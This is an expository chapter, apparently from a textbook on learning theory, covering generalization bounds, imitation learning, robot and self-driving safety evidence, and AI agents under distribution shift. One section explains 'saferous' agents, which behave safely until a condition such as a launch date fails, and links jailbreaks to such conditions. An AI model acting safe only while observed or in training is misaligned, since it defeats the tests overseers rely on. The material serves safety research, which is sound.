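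The theorem also assumes that the model gives each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer. When the model assigns equal probability to 365 dates, a program around it could detect the uncertainty and decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. They propose stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

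Achieving a low next-token loss can conflict with giving a true answer about a rare fact. For an unknown birthday, a model minimizes its expected loss by spreading probability over the possible dates, but a date sampled from those probabilities is nearly always wrong.

### A held-out test usually gives a tighter limit

For LLaMA2 with 7 billion weights, the file adds about 1.2 bits to the limit on the loss. A test on 10,000 fresh documents, using one token from each, has a margin of about 0.2 bits for the same range of losses. The test also covers new contexts and works equally well for the uncompressed model.

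Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their setting. The term for the file disappears when the model is tested on fresh problems that had no influence on it. With 4,096 such problems and 64 answers to each, the margin is 2.4 points. The developer can also test the teacher, which is more accurate, instead of the student. The fresh problems can come from a different distribution, as long as somebody can check the answers.

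Even when data are scarce, a training-set bound hardly ever gives a smaller margin than a held-out test. Suppose the developer keeps half the examples for a test. At 95 per cent confidence, the file formula applied to all the examples gives a smaller margin than the test only if the file is shorter than about 4.3 bits, however many examples there are. But a model trained on only half the examples may be worse.

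A training-set bound holds for every model at once, so it stays valid however many versions a developer tries. A test set can provide much of the same protection. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a validation set in some ways makes any class effectively small, because the developer chooses only among the candidates she tests. With 10,000 test examples, choosing the best of 1,000 finished classifiers instead of testing just one raises the margin of error from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. The training-set bound has an advantage when developers keep designing new versions in response to earlier test scores, since nobody can then list the candidates in advance.

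The file bound can also help explain why a model does well on new text, whereas a test can only show that it does. If the model's file is small compared with its training data, the model cannot have done well on those data by memorizing them all, so it must have found regularities in them. The bound makes this argument quantitative, and Finzi and colleagues use it to explain why larger models trained on more text need not overfit.

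## Robots and self-driving cars

For a robot or self-driving car, the hypothesis is a *policy*, a rule that turns sensor readings into an action. Each action affects the readings that follow, so a car that steers slightly too far to the left sees a different view of the road a moment later. Successive examples are therefore not independent, and their distribution depends on the policy in use. This differs from training a language model on text that people have already written, where the model's predictions do not alter what it reads next.

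The simplest way to train a policy is *behaviour cloning*. An expert drives, a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions, and a learner fits a policy to these pairs as it would fit a spam filter. If the class of policies is small enough, uniform convergence holds, and a developer can prove that the learned policy rarely disagrees with the expert. But the proof covers only the situations that arise while the expert drives, and once the policy drives, its mistakes lead to different situations.

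### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

Suppose a drive lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the steps when the expert drives. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that letting the policy drive instead adds at most T²ε to the expected total penalty.

To derive the bound, imagine two drives under identical conditions, one by the expert and one by the policy, and assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the policy first disagrees, both cars are in the same place. Over T steps on the expert's path, the expected number of disagreements is Tε, so the chance of at least one is at most Tε. A disagreement can spoil at most T steps. If J(π) is the expected total cost of the learned policy and J(π*) that of the expert's, then

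J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T · Tε = J(π*) + T²ε.

A car that chooses an action ten times a second makes 600 choices on a one-minute drive, so T is 600. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and mistakes had no after-effects, the car would make 0.06 mistakes per drive on average, whereas the bound allows up to 36 bad steps.

Some problems come close to this bound. One is a car that never recovers from its first mistake, for example because it leaves the road and sees only grass, which never appeared in the expert's recordings. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short calculation for this case. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and all T − t + 1 steps from then on are bad. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over all t gives about 18 bad steps per drive in the example, which is half the bound and 300 times the earlier figure of 0.06.

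### Corrections on the learner's own path

The obvious remedy is to train the policy on the situations it gets itself into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a simple procedure for this, *DAgger* ("dataset aggregation"). In the first round, the expert drives and the learner fits a policy to the recordings. In each later round, the current policy drives, and the expert states what she would have done in every situation it reached. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains again.

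The gain depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most u bad steps if the expert drives from then on, and that ε is now the policy's error rate on its own path. If the policy drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest, giving the policy one more step adds, on average, at most u times the chance of an error at that step. Repeating this until the policy drives all T steps adds at most uTε bad steps on average. If the expert can always get the car back on course within two seconds, u is 20 and the bound falls from 36 bad steps to 1.2.

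This calculation needs a policy with a low error rate on its own path, and each new policy takes a path that the learner has not yet seen. Ross and colleagues therefore use a result from online learning that makes no assumption about where the data come from. If the loss is strongly convex, a learner that always retrains on all earlier rounds does almost as well, averaged over the rounds, as the best single policy would have done on the same data. At least one of its policies must therefore do almost as well on its own path. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT if each round has unlimited data, and of order u²T² (144 million in the example) if each round has only a few drives. DAgger nevertheless outperformed earlier methods on two video games (a kart race and Super Mario Bros.).

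The proof does not cover the usual driving policy, a neural network, because the network's loss is not convex in its weights. Collecting the data is also awkward, because the expert has to judge each situation while an unfinished policy steers. Where a single mistake is irreversible, as on a cliff road, u equals the length of the remaining drive and the improvement disappears.

### When plain imitation is enough

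Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the T² came from the choice of loss and from counting errors step by step. They instead count whole drives, using the share q of drives on which the policy disagrees with the expert at least once. A car driven by the policy and one driven by the expert are in the same place until the first disagreement, so q is the same whichever is driving. If R is the largest possible total cost of a drive, the extra cost is at most R · q.

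The learner can reduce q directly if it trains with the *log loss*, the loss of next-token prediction. Adding up the log losses of the expert's actions gives the log loss of the whole drive, apart from terms that do not depend on the policy. Minimizing it therefore fits a distribution over whole drives. For a class of |Π| policies and n recorded drives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

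T affects this bound only through R. If drives are scored only on whether the car crashes, R is 1, and learning to drive for an hour takes no more recorded drives than learning to drive for a minute. Even so, for policies that fit into 8,000 bits, the formula requires about 890,000 drives to keep the extra crash rate below 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

The result assumes that the class contains the expert's own policy, which is doubtful for a human driver who notices things the cameras do not record. It also assumes that the learner uses one policy throughout the drive. With a separate policy for every step, ln |Π| grows with T, so the bound depends on T again. If the expert does not always act the same way in the same situation, the bound generally shrinks only like 1/√n.

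Under these conditions, corrections from the expert cannot improve the general guarantee. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with only two policies in which every method, with or without corrections, can incur a total loss of order T/n when the loss at each step is at most 1. Corrections can still help when each step has its own policy, and perhaps when no policy in the class matches the expert. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

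### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The argument that counts whole drives requires the policy to match the expert exactly most of the time. It can when choosing whether to brake, but a learned steering angle will nearly always differ slightly from the expert's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a case in which n examples are enough to learn a function to within about 1/n, although the learned values are never exactly right. Here q is 1 and the bound is vacuous, so any guarantee has to rely on small differences staying small.

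Engineers have a word for systems in which they do. A physical system is *stable* if the effects of a disturbance die out. In the strong version that Simchowitz and colleagues use, two runs with the same inputs that start a distance d apart are at most

C · ρᵗ · d

apart after t steps, for some ρ below 1, and the effect of any later nudge shrinks at the same rate. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a displacement of 10 centimetres is down to 3.5 centimetres after ten steps.

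Physical stability, which limits the effect of a push during a drive, is different from a learner's stability, which limits the effect of replacing an example before training. A learner that always returns "turn hard left" is stable, like the one that always returned "nothing is spam", but its policy may send the car into a wall. An unstable learner can also return physically stable policies. For example, a car may settle back into its lane under either of two policies, even though changing one recording changes which of them the learner returns.

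Simchowitz and colleagues prove that physical stability is not enough, even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Their construction includes a pair of systems, each with coordinates x and y. For one choice of the construction's parameter, x and y change at each step with no control input as follows.

| | New x | New y |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.4x + 0.6y | −0.6x + 0.2y |
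| System 2 | −0.9x + 0.6y | 0.2y |

Both systems settle to zero when they receive no outside input. In the first, x would grow by 40 per cent a step without y, but x pushes y in the opposite direction, and y pulls x back towards zero.

The experts for both systems subtract 0.6y from x, which removes this pull. They also add −1.4x in the first system and 0.9x in the second. But in the demonstrations x is zero wherever these responses would matter, so the recordings from the two systems look identical. A learner that copies the −0.6y term must still choose a response a · x without knowing which system it is in. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + a in the first system and by a − 0.9 in the second. An error in x shrinks in the first only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and in the second only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of a meets both conditions, and the best compromise, a = −0.25,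 lets an error grow by 15 per cent a step in either system, which is more than a thousandfold in 50 steps.

The full theorem adds a part of the task in which the learner cannot avoid a small error in x. For smooth policies that respond only to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise, the error when the policy runs can be 1.05 to the power of T times the error on the expert's path, up to a limit and ignoring constants. For T = 200, that factor is about 17,000. If the system is unstable without the expert, the factor can be 2 to the power of T, and no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid this.

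In a simulation of the stable construction, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell as training continued while the error in use rose, so a held-out test can mislead here. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself unless something interferes with it consistently. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better than ordinary cloning, as did *diffusion policies*, which draw actions at random from a distribution that depends on the state. Both are common in robotics. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works if the expert's own path varies enough to show how she responds to disturbances.

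These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also has continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the length of the task. But a developer cannot tell from the loss on recorded drives whether her own system's errors will grow.

### Whole environments as examples

All these difficulties come from treating each step as an example. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) treats a whole environment as one example. An environment might include a room full of obstacles, the robot's starting position and every gust of wind. The loss is computed over the entire run, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Errors can still compound within a run, but the run's loss stays between 0 and 1. If the environments come independently from one distribution, ordinary learning theory applies, including the PAC-Bayes bound from the previous section.

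A test of the method used a 75-gram drone that had to fly between cylindrical obstacles for five seconds and land safely. The learner had 100 steering rules, each of which turned the drone away from nearby obstacles with a different strength. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave each rule a probability of being picked. The theorem guaranteed, with 99 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 88.6 per cent in new environments, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

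Uniform convergence alone would have given a useful result here. For 100 rules and 1,000 environments, the union bound gives a margin of about 7 percentage points at the same confidence. The problem is therefore learnable by ERM. A PAC-Bayes bound is mainly useful for richer classes, such as the neural network in the grasping task below. The other results are from simulation.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success, per cent | Measured success, per cent |
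|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot avoiding obstacles | 100 | 82.2 | 91.3 |
| The same | 1,000 | 87.9 | 91.2 |
| The same | 10,000 | 90.4 | 91.7 |
| Robot arm grasping new objects | 2,000 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Wheeled robot, larger obstacles than in training | 5,000 | 80.3 | 91.8 |

The last row allows for a limited distribution shift. Majumdar and colleagues assume an upper limit on the divergence between the training and test distributions, here 0.082. A failure rate of 7 per cent in training environments could then become about 19 per cent in the new ones. The calculation is sound, but it requires a known limit. The researchers knew it in this experiment because they had defined both distributions.

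The drone's guarantee has a similar gap, since it covers environments from the simulator and not the netted hall where the drone flew. The drone also carried no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system in the hall worked out what such a sensor would have measured. Twenty flights are too few to check the guarantee closely, as 18 successes are compatible with a true rate from 68 to 99 per cent. Simulated environments are easy to generate, and one run of the wheeled robot takes about a hundredth of a second. A held-out test in 100,000 new environments therefore takes under 20 minutes on one processor and gives a much tighter estimate. The theorem is more useful when environments are scarce, for instance if they are real objects.

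Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address these gaps. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to get a confidence interval for real-world performance. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) combines physical stability with a learning guarantee. The design of its neural networks keeps the controlled system stable, and a PAC-Bayes bound limits the expected cost.

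The crucial assumption is still that runs are independent. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) meets it by placing obstacles at random and keeping the controller fixed, then applies uniform convergence to whole trials. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that typical reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, violates the assumption of independent examples and often the assumption of a bounded loss.

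When a buyer cannot see inside a policy, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates lower limits on the policy's average performance from test runs, using 10,000 runs for each combination of policy and disturbance. These limits apply within an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions the system is meant for. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin is about one percentage point, about the same as for the spam filter tested on 10,000 messages.

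### Miles without a death

A margin of one percentage point is acceptable for a toy drone, but fatal accidents on the road are far too rare for it. For rare events with a clean record there is a better bound. Suppose each mile involves a death with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This equals 5 per cent when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that the death rate is at most 3/n. The same reasoning gave the limit of 3 in 10,000 for a spam filter that made no mistakes on 10,000 messages.

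Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

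Even a much safer car could fail this test. A car with half the human death rate would have only about a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car ten times as safe as a human driver would pass about three times in four. Estimating a death rate takes more driving than bounding it. The relative standard error of a count of k deaths is about 1/√k, so estimating the rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

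The calculation also assumes that all the miles come from one distribution and that the car stays the same. Miles driven in sunny suburbs are weak evidence about how the car drives in snow, and miles driven before a major software update are, strictly, evidence only about the old version.

Training loss is a poor measure of safety because rare hazards hardly affect it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, compare two models that imitate human drivers. One predicts more accurately where in a wide lane a person would drive, and the other responds better to rare hazards. Suppose a hazard arises in one moment out of a million, and the first model assigns a probability of one half to hitting it. Human drivers go round it, so the model's log loss at that moment is 1 bit, which adds a millionth of a bit to the average. An improvement of a thousandth of a bit on ordinary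 roads is a thousand times larger, so the more dangerous model gets the better score. They propose a separate requirement for each aspect of good driving, which is discussed in a later case.

### Fixed rules around a learned driver

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, lead author of the 2010 paper on learnability and stability, also co-wrote the best-known argument against relying on statistics to verify that self-driving cars are safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, argues that society will expect these cars to be about a thousand times safer than human drivers, with one death in a billion hours. Verifying this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the zero-failure bound at 95 per cent confidence requires three times that distance. The developer would have to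 repeat the driving for every new version of the software. Simulation does not solve the problem, because somebody would first have to show that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

Their alternative is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of fixed mathematical rules that define when a situation is dangerous and how a car must then respond. A learned system can plan the drive as long as its actions follow these rules. The proof depends only on the rules, so it holds for any learned planner that follows them, however it was trained. In this respect RSS resembles the verifier of Amit and colleagues, which checks each answer a language model gives.

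The rule for following another car is a good example. Suppose the car in front, at speed w, brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration B. The car behind, at speed v, needs a response time r, during which it may still accelerate at a rate of up to a. After that it brakes with a deceleration of at least b. It stops in time if the gap at the start is at least

v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + a·r)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

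The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers during the response time, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. For two cars travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with r = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 40 metres. Similar rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with a limited view.

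RSS does not guarantee that a car will avoid every accident, because a car standing in traffic cannot prevent somebody from driving into it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts this and describes the guarantee as never *causing* an accident. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that accidents would disappear only if every car in traffic followed the RSS rules. It also criticizes RSS for stating the rules as equations of motion instead of in formal logic, so that nobody can derive their logical consequences.

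In RSS, responsibility for an accident depends on who failed to respond properly after the *blame time*, roughly the moment when the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds realistic delays to the model and finds that this moment can differ between the two cars, so it is no longer obvious that every accident has a blame time.

The numbers in the rules also need justification. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe gap in the example falls from 40 metres to 22. On ice, both figures may be wrong. Choosing a lower braking figure makes the proof's assumption more likely to hold, but it leaves larger gaps that other drivers will fill.

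The most serious limitation is perception. The rules apply to the positions and speeds that the car has measured, so they cannot stop it from hitting a pedestrian whom its sensors miss. For perception, the Mobileye team returns to statistics, but with redundant sensing systems. If two systems fail independently, each in about one hour out of 31,600, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure bound, each system would then need about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure, instead of 3 billion hours for the whole. This reduction depends entirely on independence, and heavy fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. Verifying that joint failures are as rare as independence implies would again take billions of hours.

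### Evidence in practice

Regulators have not settled on a required mileage or a mathematical proof as the way to show that a self-driving car is safe. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, simulations that the manufacturer has to show are credible, and reports on incidents after launch. It gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating that by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, so approval has to depend mostly on the other kinds of evidence. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a qualitative standard, that the cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

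Operators compare rates of crashes that are more common than fatal ones. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would expect from human drivers on the same kinds of roads. The distance is only a fifth of the 275 million miles, but serious injuries are frequent enough for the difference to be statistically significant. The figure covers several versions of the software in a few American cities, and it supports a claim about deaths only if the car avoids fatal crashes about as well as less severe ones.

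## Agents facing unfamiliar situations and irreversible mistakes

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to free space on its computers. The agent goes through the files one at a time and keeps or deletes each one. Most mistakes can be undone by restoring the file from a backup, but if the agent wipes the only copy of the payroll records, they are gone for good. The agent can ask an administrator what she would do with a file, but asking about every file would save her no work.

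The distribution of files changes as people start new projects and install new programs, so a test on last year's files may be a poor guide to this year's. A low average loss is not enough either, because an agent that is right about 999,999 files in a million can still make its one mistake by deleting the payroll records.

### Data that fit "safe until deployment"

Ebtekar and colleagues explain why training an agent on thousands of safe decisions does not by itself justify expecting it to go on making safe ones. They call behaviour *saferous* if it is safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. E can be any condition that holds throughout training and fails once the agent is in use, such as "the launch date has not yet passed". Every training example of a safe decision is also an example of a saferous one, so the two rules have the same loss in training and on every test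 before the launch. The word is modelled on "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise.

The condition can be something other than a date. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training) work by creating a situation where such a condition no longer holds.

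Their no-free-lunch proof only requires counting. Suppose there are n possible situations with k possible actions in each, and training reveals the right action in m of them. Exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules agree with the training data. In each remaining situation, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these rules, or 1/k of them, choose any given action. For example, if an agent must decide whether to keep or delete each of 30 kinds of file, and training covers 20 of them, 1,024 rules fit the training data. For each of the other 10 kinds, 512 of those rules keep the file and 512 delete it.

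Experience with earlier problems does not help, because the same count applies if each "situation" is a whole learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed response to each of 19 inputs, chosen from 19 possible responses, and survives a day only if it responds correctly to that day's input. If the first generation contains every possible set of responses in equal numbers, then after three days of selection only one in 19 survivors responds correctly to a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

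The count treats all rules as equally likely, which no real learner does. It therefore doesn't show that training tends to produce dangerous agents. But anyone who claims training produces safe ones has to rely on the learner's bias towards certain rules.

### A preference for short programs

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for rules that a short program can express. They build on *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It predicts with a weighted average of all computer programs, in which a program of C bits has a weight of about 2 to the power of −C, like the compressed files in the bounds for language models. Let ν(x) be the probability that one program gives to a sequence of observations x, w its weight, and M(x) the probability that the average gives. Since M(x) is at least w · ν(x),

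log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/ν(x)) + log₂(1/w).

The total log loss of the average therefore exceeds that of a 1,000-bit program by at most about 1,000 bits. Over a million predictions, the excess averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction. This bound holds for every sequence, so it needs no assumption about a distribution.

Which programs are short depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs read all the information available to the predictor's builder, including software and data that she could download. A long text then counts as simple if a short command can fetch it. They prove that another predictor can do much better than this average only if its code contains further information about the data, and that no short program can be expected to create such information. Their theorem guarantees that nobody with the same information could have predicted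 much better, but the predictions may still be inaccurate.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because nobody can determine in general which programs will ever produce an output. The theorem also applies only to the log loss, which allows a predictor to hedge by giving probabilities, whereas an agent has to choose an action, such as keeping a file or deleting it. For yes-or-no predictions, an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam gives a sequence on which the predictor is wrong every time, although always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such a sequence unnatural, because no program could generate it.

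Philosophers have also challenged the claim that this is the ideal form of learning. One objection is that its predictions depend on the choice of programming language. Defenders usually reply that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate. Another objection is that it cannot be computed, and defenders usually reply that a computer can run approximations of it. In 2023 Sven Neth argued that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge.

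The preference gives only limited protection against saferous rules. If describing E takes 20 extra bits, the plain safe rule starts with about a million times the weight, and training leaves that ratio unchanged because both rules fit the data. But a system that can already distinguish tests from ordinary use may need only a few bits to describe E. The bound on the total loss also does not limit when the losses occur. A loss of 20 bits could be spread negligibly over a million decisions, or it could all come from one decision in which the predictor assigned a probability of about one in a million to what actually happened.

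### A bound for a changed distribution

More conventional theory assumes that training and use have something in common and tries to measure how much. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the classic bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one, and let F_P(h) and F_Q(h) be the error rates of a hypothesis h on each. The bound is

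F_Q(h) ≤ F_P(h) + d + λ.

Here d is the largest difference, over all pairs of hypotheses in the class, between how often the two disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. λ is the smallest value of F_P(h*) + F_Q(h*) that any single hypothesis h* achieves.

If h errs on a new example, then either h* also errs on it or the two disagree, so F_Q(h) is at most F_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement under Q. That rate is at most d higher than their rate of disagreement under P. Under P, they can disagree only if one of them errs, so they disagree at a rate of at most F_P(h) + F_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

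A developer can estimate d from unlabelled examples, since checking whether two rules disagree does not require knowing the right answer. Uniform convergence over pairs of rules makes the estimate reliable. But measuring λ requires labels from Q, which the developer usually lacks.

Suppose 60 per cent of the files were safe to delete only because the company kept backups, and somebody then turns the backups off. The files look the same as before, so d is zero. But the right answer has changed for 60 per cent of them, and any rule is wrong about each of these either before or after the change. So λ is at least 0.6, and no number of unlabelled files would reveal it.

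If the class contains two rules that agree on everything in P and disagree on everything in Q, d is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Removing one of the rules lowers d, but λ becomes large if that rule was the right one.

### Learners that can decline to answer

An alternative to a bound that may be vacuous is a learner that abstains when it should not answer. Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Omar Montasser gave such a method in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, which may be any distribution, even one an adversary chose. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier abstains.

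For the file agent, the method first finds a rule h that fits all the training files. It then looks for another rule in the class that also fits them but disagrees with h on at least a share ε of the new files. If it finds one, it sets aside the files on which the two rules disagree. It repeats this search among the remaining files until it finds no such rule. Each round sets aside at least a share ε of the new files, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

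If the correct rule is in the class, it fits the training files, so the search would have found it if it still disagreed with h on a share ε of the new files. When the search ends, the method therefore gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on less than a share ε of the new files. It also rarely abstains on ordinary files, because the regions it sets aside contain no training files, and uniform convergence then implies that these regions have low total probability under P. For a class of VC dimension D and n examples of each kind, the error rate on new files and the abstention rate on ordinary ones both shrink roughly like √(D/n), ignoring logarithms.

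The guarantee depends on a single rule in the class being correct under both distributions, which makes λ zero. If the new files are very unlike the old ones, the classifier may abstain on all of them.

The search can also take far too long for rich classes. Since 2023, Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan have worked on *testable learning with distribution shift*, which is faster in some cases. Their learner first tests whether the unlabelled new examples resemble the training inputs enough, and returns a classifier only if they do. They give efficient methods for several standard classes, such as rules that divide space with a flat boundary, if the training inputs follow a bell curve in every direction. The test has to accept whenever the two input distributions are the same, so it cannot detect the missing backups, which change only the right answers.

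### A mentor, and a chance of catastrophe at every step

When an agent abstains, somebody else still has to decide about the file. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can leave such decisions to a mentor. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x, described by n numbers such as a file's age and size, and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what she would do and the agent does it. A *catastrophe* here is any irreparable harm.

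For each input and action there is a probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. With a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, that chance falls to 37 per cent over 100,000 steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus its own. The agent never observes μ, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred.

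Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. *Online learning*, the theory of learning one decision at a time, usually requires only that the average regret per step approach zero. A thousand errors in a million steps would be a good result by that standard, even if any one of them could destroy the payroll records. Plaut and colleagues also require the share of steps on which the agent makes a query to approach zero, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

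Without help the task is hopeless. An action that the agent has never tried may be excellent or disastrous, and it cannot find out which without trying it. Asking is useful only if an answer about one input is informative about others, so Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If x′ is an earlier input, π(x′) is the mentor's action there, and π(x) is her action at x, then

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

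Copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds little risk, and L limits how fast the added risk can grow with the distance between the two situations.

### Occasional questions are not always enough

Even with this assumption, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof uses inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and two possible actions. It divides the interval into f equal sections, and in each section one action is always safe. The risk of the other is zero at the edges and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, as steeply as local generalization permits. The safe action can differ between sections, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another.

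With L = 1, a million steps and 10,000 sections, an agent that asks the mentor 100 times knows the safe action in at most 1 per cent of the sections. It has to guess in the others, and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Over the whole run these risks add up to about 12.4, which leaves the agent a 4 in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

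The number of sections must be much larger than the number of queries and much smaller than the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million sections, a wrong action would be so harmless that the agent would get through 88 per cent of the time. The construction needs more sections as T grows, and since each can have either answer, the mentor's possible policies have infinite VC dimension. The learner in the no-free-lunch argument for classification also fails because there are too many independent unknowns.

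### When to ask

If the class of policies is simple enough, a short algorithm works. It assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class Π, from which it selects a finite set of representative policies. All of them start with equal weight. At each step the agent does the following:

1. With probability p, it asks the mentor as a spot check, and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
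2. Otherwise it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks at the action this policy proposes.
3. If the mentor has already taken that action on a sufficiently similar input, the agent takes it too. If not, it asks.

The spot checks are a version of *Hedge*, a standard method in online learning, and they limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The similarity check limits the harm from each difference. If the agent copies an action that the mentor took in a situation at most r away from the current one, local generalization bounds the added risk by L · r.

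With one number per input (n = 1) and a million steps (T = 1,000,000), the paper's settings give p = 0.1 and r = 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 errors, each adding at most 0.0001 · L to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of at most about 0.01 · L. In general, Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps on which the agent makes a query shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and factors that do not depend on T.

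For the guarantee to hold when an adversary may choose every input, Π must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force in the prediction game. If the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that no region is more than a fixed number of times as likely as under a uniform distribution, a finite VC dimension d is enough. Cut-offs have a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep forcing mistakes by choosing inputs from ever narrower intervals. Smoothness makes such inputs very unlikely.

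Both dimensions matter because they keep the set of representative policies small enough for Hedge, though the set can still be very large. With smooth inputs, (41/ε)ᵈ representatives are enough for every policy in Π to have one that agrees with it on all but a share ε of a uniform distribution. With ε = 0.0001 and d = 10, that is about 10⁵⁶ policies. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to this number, so it would take far too long to run as written.

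Hedge is also a stable learner. With the same settings, replacing only one of the mentor's answers changes the probability of picking any given policy by at most about 1.4 per cent. But stability only limits the influence of a single answer, and cannot supply the answer that is missing in an unfamiliar situation.

### The cost of describing a situation

The rates depend heavily on n, the number of numbers that describe a situation. The following figures leave out constants and logarithms.

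| Numbers per situation | Regret after a million steps | Share of queries after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 per cent | 1 million |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25 per cent | 10 billion |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72 per cent | 10⁴² |

The logarithm alone would multiply the figures in the regret column by about 14. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can eventually become both safe and self-sufficient, but it gives no useful figure for an agent whose input comes from a camera.

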